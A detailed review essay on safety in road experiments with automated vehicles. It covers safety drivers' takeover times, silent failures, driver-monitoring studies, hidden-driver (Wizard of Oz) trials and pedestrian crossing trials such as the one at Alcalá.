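People take control more slowly when they have more time. They first check the mirrors or adjust their position, so a long takeover time may reflect good judgement. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations, where a collision was at most eight seconds away or participants were told to react as fast as possible, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent.

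Holding a device delays takeover because people have to put it down and move their hands back to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the warning. Visual warnings work poorly because a person looking elsewhere may not see them. Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

### What these times mean for a safety driver

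Most of these experiments make the safety driver's task look easier than it is, because the car asked participants to take over in 486 of the 520 conditions. A safety driver gets no such request when the system fails silently. The averages also exclude participants who never responded, who would be the most dangerous in traffic.

In some ways, the experiments make taking over look harder than it is for a safety driver. In 377 of the 520 conditions, participants were doing something else, such as reading or watching a film, when they had to take over. They were also mostly ordinary drivers, whereas a safety driver has trained for the work and should already be watching the road with hands and feet ready.

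The statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the data makes it possible to adjust roughly for both. It predicts the logarithm of the takeover time, so each change in conditions multiplies the time by a fixed factor. Its starting point is a person in a Level 3 car who is busy with a hands-free visual task and hears a warning in an urgent situation. The predicted time is 2.15 seconds. Removing the warning multiplies this by 1.24, removing the visual task multiplies it by 0.91, and making the person responsible for watching the road, as at Level 2, multiplies it by 0.75:

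2.15 × 1.24 × 0.91 × 0.75 ≈ 1.8 seconds

If the person also has to take other road users into account, a further factor of 1.20 brings the time to about 2.2 seconds.

An average of around two seconds is well within the 4.2 seconds available from the 40-metre braking point at Alcalá, but leaves no margin in the 1.8 seconds available from 20 metres.

This estimate is probably optimistic for a silent failure. Only 34 of the 520 conditions had no takeover request, and in those the timing started at a critical event, such as another vehicle braking. It is harder to notice that a car is failing to slow for a distant pedestrian. The timing also stopped at the driver's first action, before the brakes had reached full force.

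The average takeover time is a poor guide to the slowest responses, which matter most for collisions. For example, if drivers' times average 2.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds and follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 2% of takeovers will last longer than 4.2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from much rarer extremes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe.

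Repeated takeovers are another reason to be cautious about the published averages. In 92 of the 129 studies, participants went through more than one condition, and people responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. This suggests that practice helps safety drivers, but the averages come partly from people who had taken over a few minutes earlier, while a safety driver may not have had to do so for days.

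A driver who responds quickly can still respond wrongly. OEM Off-Highway's *New Report Analyzes Safety of Humans Reacting to Autonomous Vehicle Failures* describes a simulator study by the Mineta Transportation Institute, in which 40 people took over after the automation failed at 55 or 65 mph. More than three-quarters steered and accelerated instead of braking, and a third of those believed afterwards that they had braked. Half of the participants did not notice the visual part of the warning. Everyone performed better at 55 mph.

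Accelerating may be harmless on an open road but disastrous in front of a crosswalk. Researchers who record only when the driver first acted would count it as a successful takeover in both cases.

### Looking at an obstacle and still hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied silent failures in a real car. The participants were 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked as test drivers or on automated driving. Each supervised an automated Volvo from the driver's seat for about 30 minutes on a Swedish test track, while it followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h. The automation drove almost perfectly. Then the lead car swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag.

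The obstacle came fully into view about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it. At 70 km/h, the car would cover 58 metres in that time and need 27 metres for emergency braking, so participants who chose to brake had about 1.6 seconds to start. They could also steer round the obstacle, and there was no other traffic to avoid.

In the first of three experiments, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise a car, which braked for an obstacle by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one person started steering before the automatic braking began.

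In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, and the researchers did much more to keep participants attentive. In the second experiment, 16 people read a manual that emphasised their responsibility for safety, and received a reminder whenever they looked away for too long. Five hit the garbage bag. In the third, 60 people had half an hour of training, most of them in a classroom. They learned that the car could not detect objects on the road and watched videos of situations in which they would have to act. Sixteen hit the obstacle.

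Of the 76 people who had to avoid the obstacle themselves, 21 (28%) hit it, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 39%. Victor and colleagues report that the drivers who hit it had their eyes on it, and that some also had their hands on the wheel.

Interviews suggest why the drivers who crashed did not act. Many said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. One recalled thinking, "no it might handle this". Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who did not. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been explaining their inaction to themselves, but the difference is large.

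These drivers completed the first step of a takeover, seeing the obstacle, but did not recognise in time that the car was going to hit it, which is the second step. Half an hour of nearly perfect driving had influenced them more than explicit training about what the car could not do. Waiting to see what the car would do was a sensible response to that experience, but it used up the time they needed.

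Experiencing an earlier failure did not prevent collisions either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag. Six of the 16 participants did not intervene. The other ten had seen that the car could make a mistake, yet the share of participants who then hit the bag was similar to that in the third experiment, which had no drift.

A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, had similar results. Participants encountered hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, both while driving manually and while supervising a car that steered itself. There was no consistent difference in how soon they looked at a hazard, but with the automation on, they started to brake or steer later and came closer to a collision. When driving manually, most acted before the hazard became urgent.

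The 28% is not an estimate of how often safety drivers miss failures. Victor and colleagues' participants knew they were in an experiment, another person in the car was acting as a safety driver, and a balloon is less alarming to hit than a pedestrian. Two of the five who hit the garbage bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. A safety driver has clearer orders to expect failure, but may supervise the same car for months and so have much longer to come to trust it.

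The findings are a strong argument against instructing a safety driver to wait until danger is imminent, as at Alcalá. That instruction requires the driver to give the car time to act, which these participants did by mistake. A rule to brake whenever the car has not slowed by a set point relies less on the driver predicting what the car will do.

### Detecting inattention

The reminders in Victor and colleagues' second experiment appeared when a participant looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, or for most of a 12-second period. Nobody who received them looked away for longer than eight seconds, whereas more than a third of the participants without reminders had. Shortly before reaching the obstacle, participants were looking at the road 93% of the time in the second and third experiments, compared with 76% in the first.

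Whether the reminders improved takeovers is much less clear. The experiment without reminders can't be used for comparison, because its car braked by itself. In the third experiment, half the participants also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 hit the obstacle, compared with seven of the 30 who received only reminders to watch the road. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that having hands on the wheel helped.

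There is even less evidence of a benefit from the head-tracking system that Gerling Konrad and colleagues tested in Sydney. At the junction the researchers analysed, all seven people had a regular level of attention on their first lap. Only two kept it up on every later lap, and the other five had low attention on at least one.

The researchers used an algorithm to group the laps by similarity. They did not check independently whether drivers in the "low" group had missed anything important. The system was also limited to objects up to 15 metres ahead, a distance a car covers in 1.8 seconds at 30 km/h, so a company could learn little from it about whether the driver had been looking far enough down the road. The system gave no warnings during the laps, and nobody had to take over because of a failure.

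Other researchers have tried to assess the driver's state from physiological signals. In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) had four men supervise an automated Toyota Prius on public highways while wearing a wristband that recorded heart rate, blood volume pulse, skin temperature, the skin's electrical activity and arm movement. A co-pilot took the drivers through 16 scenarios that varied, among other things, whether they watched the road and whether they held the wheel. A neural network then used 30-second stretches of data to classify each driver's awareness into one of four levels.

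A model trained on one person's data classified that person correctly 92.68% of the time on average. When the researchers trained a model on several people, accuracy fell to 54%. They conclude that a monitoring system needs to learn each driver's own physiology, which seems plausible, since a heart rate that is high for one person may be normal for another.

The higher figure probably overstates how well such a system would work on a new day. Each 30-second stretch began three seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring stretches shared 27 seconds of data. Because Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues divided the stretches at random between training and testing, the network could often be tested on data nearly identical to its training data. The movement sensor may also have helped it recognise whether the driver was holding the wheel. A fairer test would train the model on one day's driving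 and test it on another's.

Neither the camera study nor the wristband study measured whether monitoring led to faster or better takeovers. Such a monitor could still be useful for ending a shift when a driver stops looking at the road. It would have missed most of the problem Victor and colleagues described, because a driver can watch an obstacle closely while expecting the car to avoid it.

### Experiments with trained drivers

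Few of these experiments tested people whose work resembles a safety driver's. The four men in the wristband study came closest, because their university had certified them to operate the experimental car and they already knew its software. But the study examined their physiology, and four people are too few to estimate how often trained drivers miss a failure.

Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, studied eight senior Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners. Each sat in the back of a car in real traffic jams, at a mock driver's position with a steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A professional driver, hidden behind a partition, drove the car as a Level 3 system would, and a researcher triggered takeover requests.

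The participants could take their eyes off the road while the system was active, but they generally kept watching, anticipated conflicts and stayed physically ready to take control. This suggests that experienced professionals may supervise more actively than ordinary drivers, at least for short periods. However, Bazilinskyy and colleagues had asked them to say aloud what they were thinking and noticing, which may have kept them attentive. The participants took over by pressing two buttons, so the study could not show how well they would have controlled the car.

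Bazilinskyy and colleagues also review experiments on real roads, which suggest that simulator studies overestimate some takeover times and underestimate others. In one experiment, people responded to takeover requests faster than in simulators, and in others they became faster over several rides. In another, however, drivers' visual attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of normal manual driving. A safety driver who has been looking elsewhere might therefore brake within two or three seconds but choose where to steer before fully taking in the surrounding traffic.

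## Studies that keep participants out of the lane or hide a human driver

Because even an attentive safety driver may recognise a failure too late, many researchers design their studies so that no participant's safety depends on a takeover. Some keep participants out of the vehicle's path and ask them to watch it, or to signal when they would cross. Others disguise a human-driven car as an automated one, so there is no automated system to fail. However, both approaches make it harder to tell how people would behave in front of a real automated vehicle.

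### Watching from the footway

Parkin, Crawford and colleagues (2022), in *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles*, recruited 134 people to compare how much pedestrians, cyclists and drivers trust an automated vehicle. On campus roads in Bristol, without public traffic, an automated Land Rover turned into a side road, overtook a parked car and drove over a zebra crossing, and in some runs it had to give way to someone. The pedestrians and cyclists watched from the footway. The cyclists pushed their bicycles between vantage points to help them stay in the role. The drivers sat in the front passenger seat, beside a safety driver who never had to intervene.

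Members of the research team took the participants' place in the road. One rode a bicycle towing a child trailer and another pushed a pushchair, with dummies instead of children. The trial still relied on the automated system and the safety driver to protect these staff, who presumably knew what the vehicle was supposed to do. Parkin and colleagues do not state how far from the lane the participants stood to watch or how fast the vehicle went, so readers cannot calculate how much protection the footway gave.

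Ninety-five participants completed enough circuits of the road course for the analysis, 60 of them outside the vehicle. They rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each manoeuvre, and average ratings ranged from 7.7 to 8.4. Trust was higher when the vehicle waited for an oncoming cyclist before overtaking the parked car (8.2) than when the road was clear (7.7). At the zebra crossing, trust was slightly lower with a pedestrian present (8.1) than without one (8.4), perhaps because the pedestrian reminded people of what could go wrong.

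Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers gave similar ratings, and Parkin and colleagues conclude that public information about automated vehicles need not differ between these groups. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because all three groups rated the vehicle from a place of safety, and no pedestrian or cyclist had to step or ride in front of it.

*Effect of vehicle external acceleration signal light on pedestrian-vehicle interaction* (Li, Pan and Xiang, 2023) describes an experiment in which 33 participants stood 1.60 metres outside a crosswalk while an experimenter drove a car towards them. From 35 metres away the car slowed to a stop, kept a constant speed or accelerated over the crosswalk, and participants pressed a stopwatch when they recognised which. A light on the car showed green for slowing, white for constant speed and red for accelerating. Participants recognised acceleration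 correctly 67% of the time without the light and 100% of the time with it.

Li and colleagues list three safety provisions: the driver had to keep a safe distance from pedestrians, there was no other traffic, and participants did not have to cross. They set no fixed speed for the car. The study is about how automated vehicles might communicate, but a human drove throughout, so it provides no evidence about supervising automation.

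### Signalling instead of crossing

Researchers can study crossing decisions without putting anyone in the road by asking participants to signal when they would cross. In *The Effectiveness of eHMI Displays on Pedestrian–Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, Alhawiti, Kwigizile and colleagues (2024) had 31 people stand at a kerb at Western Michigan University while a four-seat pod, controlled remotely by the researchers, approached at about 4 mph. The pod carried an external human-machine interface (eHMI), a light or display that shows people outside what a vehicle is doing.

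The pod started 50 metres away and turned on its display at about 40 metres. Participants raised a hand as soon as they felt it was safe to cross. They knew the pod might not stop, and in the practice run it stopped 1.5 to 2 metres from them. Of the 31 participants, 27 were willing to cross when the display combined a flashing green light, a robot symbol and a countdown, but only two were willing when there was no display.

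Alhawiti and colleagues take this as evidence that clear displays are critically important. But at 4 mph the pod needs about 22 seconds to cover 40 metres, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds. On an ordinary street, most people would probably have crossed long before the pod arrived. These participants were told to concentrate on the display and had nothing to gain by reaching the other side. They may have kept their hands down only because the pod had not yet signalled to them.

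Participants who signalled when they would cross were also oddly cautious in the pilot work for *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles*, a Delft University of Technology thesis by Rodríguez Palmeiro (2017). Four people stood beside a closed road and raised a hand, or took a step, at the last moment they would have crossed in front of an approaching car. The distance to the car at that moment, called the critical gap, ranged from 30 to 100 metres. Rodríguez Palmeiro considered this unrealistically large for a car that started at 30 km/h and soon slowed to 15. Even at 30 km/h, a car takes 12 seconds to cover 100 metres. Some participants also found it unnatural to raise a hand.

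The main experiment, with 24 participants, used a more natural procedure. Each participant stood with their back to the road until the car was 70 metres away and travelling at 25 km/h. They then turned round, walked to a mark on the pavement, stepped forward as soon as they would be willing to cross, and stepped back when they no longer would. The car slowed to 10–15 km/h about 20 metres away, then either stopped or drove past. The consent form included an instruction not to cross "under any circumstances".

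Rodríguez Palmeiro reports that the shorter starting distance made the gaps more realistic. Some of that improvement was unavoidable, because a person who first sees a car at 70 metres cannot report a gap of 100 metres. The improvement does not show that participants had begun to judge the car as they would on their way to work.

### How researchers conceal the driver

The Delft experiment was also a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a vehicle that appears automated. The technique lets researchers study reactions to vehicles that do not exist yet or would be too unreliable to drive near people. In *Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles*, Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues (2016) noted that researchers had mostly used it in driving simulators, and they themselves tried it with pedestrians in real traffic.

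At Delft, researchers disguised who was driving. The passenger sat in full view and drove a Toyota Prius with a joystick connected to a laptop. The person in the driver's seat behaved like an ordinary motorist in some runs and read a newspaper in others. Neither had to look through a costume or a darkened window. The person in the driver's seat could take manual control at once if the joystick failed, but no emergency occurred.

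That backup was probably least reliable in the runs with the newspaper, because someone reading, or convincingly pretending to read, sees the road poorly and would depend on the passenger for a warning. The joystick may also have changed how the car moved. After the pilots, Rodríguez Palmeiro suspected that the car approached more slowly under joystick control, and added runs in which the passenger drove by joystick while the decoy posed as a normal driver.

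A more common disguise is a costume that makes the driver look like an empty seat. Researchers often call this the ghost driver method. In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a costume they built for a Nissan Leaf at the University of Nottingham. They covered a frame of reinforced cardboard with seat material and cut a slot in the headrest at the driver's eye level. Semi-transparent black fabric covered the slot, so the driver could see ahead and to the sides while a passer-by saw only a dark headrest. The driver wore black gloves and held the lower part of the steering wheel to keep their arms below the window.

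The driver first learned the route without the costume, then practised wearing it in a quieter part of the campus, and finally drove the real route in it. A second researcher, who posed as a passenger, sat in the back in plain view and worked the car's displays. The two talked constantly so that together they would notice every pedestrian.

The Nottingham route was open to the public and had a 20 mph limit, three zebra crossings and one other place where people often crossed. The hidden driver drove cautiously and gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. Large and colleagues analysed video of 520 pedestrians, and 64 people answered a survey. The pedestrians walked in front of the car, so the hidden driver protected them, not separation from the car.

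In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024), 37 cyclists each rode eight times past a Toyota Yaris on the Delft campus. The driver wore a seat costume for half of those passes. The car approached at about 10 km/h and stopped with its front corner about 1.5 metres from the cycle path. Fences and guards kept everyone else away.

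### Whether people believe the disguise

A hidden driver is useful only if people notice that the driver's seat looks empty. In the first session run by Berge and colleagues, the cyclists did not know that the car might appear driverless, and only 11 of the 37 mentioned afterwards that it had sometimes appeared to have no driver. In the second session, the cyclists were asked to look for a driver, and they answered correctly in 127 of 136 passes (93%).

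Most of the cyclists could therefore see the empty seat but had not remarked on it while riding normally. They had probably used the car's speed and position to judge whether it was a hazard. This weakens any conclusion about how cyclists react to driverless cars, because a cyclist who has not noticed that the driver is missing is reacting to the car as a slow, ordinary Toyota.

At Nottingham, 33 of the 64 survey respondents thought the car was driving itself, 20 were unsure and the rest thought it was not. Large and colleagues combine the first two groups and count the disguise as successful for more than 80% of respondents, though only 52% believed the car was driving itself. The survey attracted people who had shown a noticeable interest in the car, so belief among all 520 pedestrians may have been lower or higher.

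Berge and colleagues summarize other studies in which 40% to 100% of participants believed the car was driving itself. They give the 40% figure for the Delft joystick experiment, although Rodríguez Palmeiro reports that a majority of its participants thought the car had driven itself at least some of the time. The figure seems to depend heavily on how researchers word the question and whether they count partial belief.

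### The risks that remain

Using a hidden human driver avoids the difficulties of supervising automation. No software is driving, so none can fail unnoticed, and nobody has to take back control from it. The remaining dangers include those of any car, such as the driver overlooking someone, the brakes failing, or a pedestrian stepping out too late for any driver to stop.

The costume adds to the first of these dangers. A fabric-covered slot must let through less light than a clear windscreen, and a driver who can hold only the lower part of the wheel may find it harder to swerve. Large and colleagues give no measurement of the driver's field of view. They tested only in dry, bright daylight, when such a slot would do least harm, so their experience cannot justify using the costume at dusk or in rain.

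The displays added a different danger because the driver controlled the brakes while the researcher in the back switched the display to a message that the car was giving way. If the researcher had switched it too early, a pedestrian could have trusted the message while the car was still moving at speed. Li and colleagues cite a warning from a virtual-reality study that a display contradicting the vehicle's movement could have fatal consequences. The Nottingham pair reduced this risk by practising the sequence and changing the display as braking began.

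An apparently driverless car also attracts attention. On the first day at Nottingham, a group of students stepped into the road, walked up to the side of the car and noticed the driver's arms. Two others followed the car to the car park where the researchers prepared it. From the second day, researchers stationed along the route also had to keep curious people away. Some pedestrians paused in the middle of the road to take photographs. People took an average of 8.5 seconds to cross when the car displayed a smiling face, compared with 7.6 seconds with no display.

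The cyclists at Delft also changed their behaviour when they tried to see who was driving. They looked at the car for 45% of the ten seconds before passing it, up from 27% without that task, and slowed down a little more. This was harmless on a closed path, but in traffic a cyclist searching one car for a driver has less attention for everything else.

A Wizard of Oz study therefore roughly meets Templeton's standard for road testing, that the vehicle should be no more dangerous than one driven by an ordinary motorist. It may be safer than that at low speed, with a practised driver who gives way to everyone. But the comparison has to include the risks from the driver's costume and the curiosity it arouses. At Nottingham, the pedestrians exposed to these risks had not agreed to take part.

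### Deciding when nothing can hit you

Some participants in controlled studies said the setting affected how they felt. One of Berge's cyclists concluded from the car's speed that "this vehicle for sure won't hit me". Another felt safer on campus and said, "I know I'm participating in the experiment." People who think like this might accept a smaller gap than they would in traffic.

Removing the danger could also make people more cautious. Participants lose nothing by waiting for a perfectly safe moment, which in ordinary life would make them late. This could explain both the 100-metre gap in the Delft pilot and the reluctance to cross in front of a pod moving at 4 mph. Because the setting can make people more or less cautious, researchers cannot correct for it by adding or subtracting a few metres.

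The Nottingham pedestrians had somewhere to go, and they behaved very differently from the Michigan participants. In the video, only four people crossed behind the car, and nearly everyone else crossed in front of it, whether or not it had a display. Of the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 25 had not realised that the car had a display until after they decided, and only ten said it had influenced them. In Michigan, just two of 31 people were willing to cross without a display.

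The two situations differed. The Nottingham car slowed visibly and always gave way, mostly at marked crossings, while the Michigan participants had heard repeatedly that the pod might not stop. Even so, the contrast suggests that asking people to stare at a display and raise a hand greatly exaggerates how much displays matter on a real street.

Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, criticise closed-road studies for removing the risks that pedestrians face in traffic. Their 33 participants instead spent 20 minutes repeatedly walking over a 15-metre zebra crossing without traffic lights, in a part of a Chinese city where commercial robotaxis operate. A car from the robotaxi company Pony.ai drove back and forth under automated control among buses, trucks and ordinary cars, and its safety driver never intervened.

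Participants were responsible for judging when it was safe to cross. If the Pony.ai car had failed to yield, they would have depended on its safety driver, who could not have stopped a truck or another company's robotaxi. Chang and colleagues give no vehicle speeds or distances, so readers cannot calculate how much time that driver would have had.

Chang and colleagues report that trust in automated vehicles rose after the crossings. People who described themselves as error-prone pedestrians also trusted the vehicles more, and they suggest this was because the cars responded safely whenever participants made mistakes. If so, the link should have been stronger after the crossings than before. The final statistical model contains no such difference, so these people may have been more trusting from the start.

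The task was still unnatural in real traffic. Chang and colleagues asked participants, who wore sensors, to cross as many times as they could, and told them that the car was "fully unmanned" although a safety driver sat in the front. The participants faced real danger but had no reason of their own to cross. The study had no comparison group watching from the footway, so it cannot show what was gained by exposing participants to that danger.

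### What separated studies can measure

Researchers who keep participants out of the road can reasonably reply that many of their questions can be answered without putting anyone in danger. Berge's cyclists did not have to risk a collision to show whether they could see a driver. Li's participants could recognise from beside the road that a car was accelerating as well as they could have from the kerb edge. Keeping participants out of the road makes little difference to studies of perception, except that people are more attentive when they know what to look for.

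The defence is weaker for trust. Parkin and colleagues wanted participants to meet the vehicle themselves, but ruled this out "for safety and insurance reasons". They argue that people readily imagine themselves in another person's place, and cite research on empathy for pain. Participants' comments also suggested that they felt involved, so they could plausibly have formed a genuine impression of the vehicle by watching. But a person can rate their trust in a car at 8 out of 10 while watching from the footway and still hesitate to step in front of it.

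Stated intentions are even weaker evidence, because researchers have to assume that people would do what they signal. These intentions are most useful for comparing conditions in the same study. If every participant is too cautious by about 20 metres, for example, researchers could still find that participants leave more room for one kind of car than for another.

The Delft joystick experiment aimed at such a comparison. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, the published version of the study, Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues suggest that pedestrians might become stressed and cautious when a driver makes no eye contact and is busy with something else. In the thesis, most participants said that the car's appearance had influenced them, but neither their critical gaps nor their stress ratings differed significantly between the versions of the car. Appearance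 may matter less than people think, but a step on the pavement may also have been too crude a measure, or 24 people too small a sample, to detect a real effect.

### Where the distances come from

Some distances in these papers that could be mistaken for safety margins were chosen for other reasons. After pilot tests, Berge and colleagues chose a speed of 10 km/h and a stopping point 1.5 metres from the cycle path because that combination made it unclear who would go first. That distance would be a poor safety margin for an automated car, which would cover it in about half a second if it failed to stop. The arrangement was acceptable because the hidden driver knew where to stop, and the fences and guards dealt with other dangers.

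Delft participants turned to face the car when it was 70 metres away. This distance was also chosen for measurement, to produce believable gaps. Alhawiti and colleagues say they chose a speed of 4 mph for safety and to allow time to read the display. They give no reason for stopping the pod 1.5 to 2 metres away in the practice run.

| Study | Participants | Who controlled the vehicle | Speed | Distance and stated purpose |
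|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkin and colleagues | 134 recruited, 95 analysed on the road | Automated system with a safety driver, who never intervened | Not stated | On the footway for safety and insurance reasons; no distance stated |
| Li and colleagues | 33 | Visible human driver | Not fixed | 1.60 m outside the crosswalk; no reason given in the methods |
| Alhawiti and colleagues | 31 | Remote operator | About 4 mph | At the kerb, with hand signals for safety |
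| Rodríguez Palmeiro | 24 | Passenger with a joystick; decoy driver never had to take over | 25 km/h, slowing to 10–15 km/h | On the pavement; car first seen at 70 m, for measurement |
| Berge and colleagues | 37 | Human driver, hidden in half the passes | About 10 km/h | Car stopped 1.5 m from the cycle path, for measurement |
| Large and colleagues | 520 filmed, 64 surveyed | Hidden human driver | Within a 20 mph limit | None; pedestrians crossed in front |
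| Chang and colleagues | 33 | Automated system with a safety driver, who never intervened | Not stated | None; participants crossed in live traffic |

The 1.60 metres in Li's study is the hardest figure to interpret, because the methods do not explain why the people stood that far outside the crosswalk. The distance may have been chosen for measurement, since the researchers used it again in a second experiment, filming the approaching car with a camera 1.65 metres above the ground to imitate the view of a pedestrian preparing to cross. Standing 1.6 metres from the lane would not give a driver enough time to stop a car that swerved towards someone at 30 km/h.

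A research team that copied the distance because an earlier study had used it without injury could therefore be relying on a margin that nobody had calculated. The team would also be replacing a human driver with someone who only supervised. To judge whether the distance was still adequate, it would need to consider its own car's speed, the failures that car might have and the time its safety driver would need to respond.

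## Studies in which participants cross in front of the vehicle

At Alcalá, volunteers walked into the lane as a car approached under computer control, with no hidden human driver. Izquierdo and colleagues write that, apart from their own preliminary work, they found no earlier study in which people could cross freely in front of a working automated vehicle in real driving conditions. The Carlos III campus study had come close to this, but with a slower vehicle. Because no line kept the Alcalá volunteers at a distance, they depended for their safety on the car, the people who could stop it and their own caution.

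### The Alcalá crosswalk trial

The volunteers took part in pairs. One rode in the front passenger seat while the other acted as the pedestrian, and they swapped after five runs. They were university staff, friends, relatives and others, with an average age of about 40. The researchers excluded anyone under 18 because the trial was so novel.

Each run needed three staff: the safety driver, someone to give commands to the car's software, and someone to tell the pedestrian when to start. The system supervisor in the rear seat had an emergency stop. With only three staff, the supervisor presumably also started each test, and may have been looking at a screen instead of the crosswalk.

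The researchers chose a single-lane road with little traffic. The crosswalk led to a central island, where a second crosswalk continued across the path of vehicles coming the other way. The researchers told the volunteers to stop at the island. If the volunteers remembered this instruction, the danger was limited to one lane and one car.

In the related trial by Martín Serrano and colleagues, parked cars and plants blocked the pedestrians' view, so they had to take two or three steps before they could see the car. These obstacles would also have blocked the safety driver's view of the pedestrians, although the driver knew where to expect them.

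Izquierdo and colleagues presented the driver to the volunteers as a legal formality, but they wrote in their paper's safety statement that they could have run the car without a driver and chose not to, so that a human could always intervene. Presenting the driver as a formality may have made the volunteers safer, because people who expect no help have more reason to look after themselves.

The sun visor that hid the driver may have weakened supervision. An opaque visor that hides the driver's eyes from a pedestrian also hides the pedestrian's eyes from the driver. The driver may still have seen the pedestrian's body below the visor, but Izquierdo and colleagues do not say how much of the crosswalk was visible. A driver who has a partly blocked view and has been told to wait before braking is a weaker safeguard than one who has a clear view and is free to brake early.

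### Why the braking profile mattered more than the driver

The researchers programmed the car to brake at a fixed distance from the crosswalk, measured by satellite positioning, whether or not anyone crossed. Because the car did not need to recognise a pedestrian in order to stop, failing to detect someone could not have caused a collision in these runs. The remaining dangers were an error in the car's estimate of its position, a command that never reached the brakes, or a fault in the brakes themselves.

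The planned braking was also mild. From 40 metres it was about an eighth of what emergency braking can achieve on a dry road, and from 20 metres about a quarter. Izquierdo and colleagues say that even the harder braking left "a substantial margin for reaction". The brakes did have plenty of force in reserve, but the driver had less margin, with only 1.8 seconds to notice and act if the car failed to brake at the 20-metre mark.

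The brakes could also have released after starting to work. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, the pedestrian entered the lane when the car was 8 metres away and travelling at 17 km/h, or 14 km/h according to an earlier version of the paper. At 17 km/h, emergency braking takes 1.6 metres. If the brakes had released as the pedestrian entered the lane, the driver would have had the other 6.4 metres, or about 1.4 seconds, to react. The pedestrian would still have been in the road, since walking across a 3.5-metre lane takes about 2.5 seconds. The driver would at least have felt the car stop slowing, which is easier to notice than braking that never starts.

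The volunteers' own caution also protected them. In the run the researchers illustrate with photographs, the pedestrian sees the car, hesitates and crosses only when it has almost stopped. On average, volunteers entered the lane when the car was further away if it braked gently from 40 metres than if it braked harder from 20 metres. Many were evidently waiting for signs that it was slowing. If the brakes had failed completely, those volunteers would probably have stayed on the pavement.

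A light strip on the front bumper may have weakened this protection. In half of the runs in which the car stopped, the strip was red while the car cruised and turned green when it was due to brake. The volunteers had learned that green meant the car had detected something in its path and was "acting accordingly". In fact, the light and the brakes were both triggered at set distances, so the light might have turned green even if the brakes had failed. When the car braked gently, volunteers stepped out even earlier if they saw the green light. When it braked harder, the light made them more confident that the car would yield, but they did not cross earlier.

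Martín Serrano and colleagues used a safer sequence. Their light turned green only after the car had covered 30% of its braking distance, about 1.5 seconds into the gentle braking and 0.8 seconds into the harder braking. The delay gave staff a little time to notice a failure before participants got the signal to cross.

In the first run, the car drove past without stopping, so no planned braking protected anyone. The volunteers knew about this run in advance, and in Martín Serrano and colleagues' version they only turned and watched, so they were as safe as any pedestrian who stays on the pavement. If someone had stepped out by mistake, a person in the car would have had to stop it.

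Including this opening run, the 32 volunteers met the car in 160 passes. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk of a collision is 3/160, about 1.9%, or one pass in 53. This is slightly lower than the bound of one in 43 from the 128 runs in which the car stopped, but the extra 32 passes provide little evidence about the risk of crossing, because no crossing was planned in them.

A car that hit someone on one in every 100 passes would have had a 20% chance of completing all 160 without a collision. To show from the number of passes alone that the risk was below one in 10,000 per pass, the team would have needed 30,000 passes without a collision, or 6,000 volunteers at five passes each. The fixed braking point and the low deceleration are much better reasons to believe that the trial was safe.

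The record may also leave out some of the most useful runs. Thirty-four people joined the trial, but the researchers discarded the data from two who couldn't finish because of technical problems. This is reasonable in a study of pedestrian behaviour, but a safety record should include those problems, and anyone judging the trial would want to know whether they involved the brakes or only a camera.

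After the trial, 24 of the 32 volunteers were more confident about meeting an automated vehicle as a pedestrian, and only one was less confident. They gained that confidence from a car that would have stopped even if they had not been there, whereas a car in ordinary traffic has to detect pedestrians before it can stop for them.

### A dead man's handle at Lincoln

Soni and Fox, of the University of Lincoln, wanted to study what happens when a vehicle sometimes does not give way, so they could not rely on a car that always stopped. If an automated vehicle yields to everyone, pedestrians can learn to walk in front of it whenever they like, and it may never get through a crowd. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem. Soni and Fox tested a possible solution based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

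The Sequential Chicken model divides both routes into short steps. On each turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose to advance one step (slow) or two (fast). Whoever slows down loses time. If neither does, both receive a much larger penalty, expressed as the number of seconds a person would give up to avoid it. The best strategy for each is to become more likely to slow down as they get closer, but never certain to. Whenever the vehicle predicted a conflict, it made this choice every half second, either keeping its speed or halving it.

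A pedestrian who knows that the vehicle may not yield has a reason to give way. But the vehicle's standard software would have stopped or steered round anyone it detected, so the researchers removed pedestrians from its depth images. A separate program still tracked them for the game. Soni and Fox acknowledge that removing pedestrians created a severe risk, because several layers of protection depended on those images, but they consider it "fully mitigated" by the dead man's handle.

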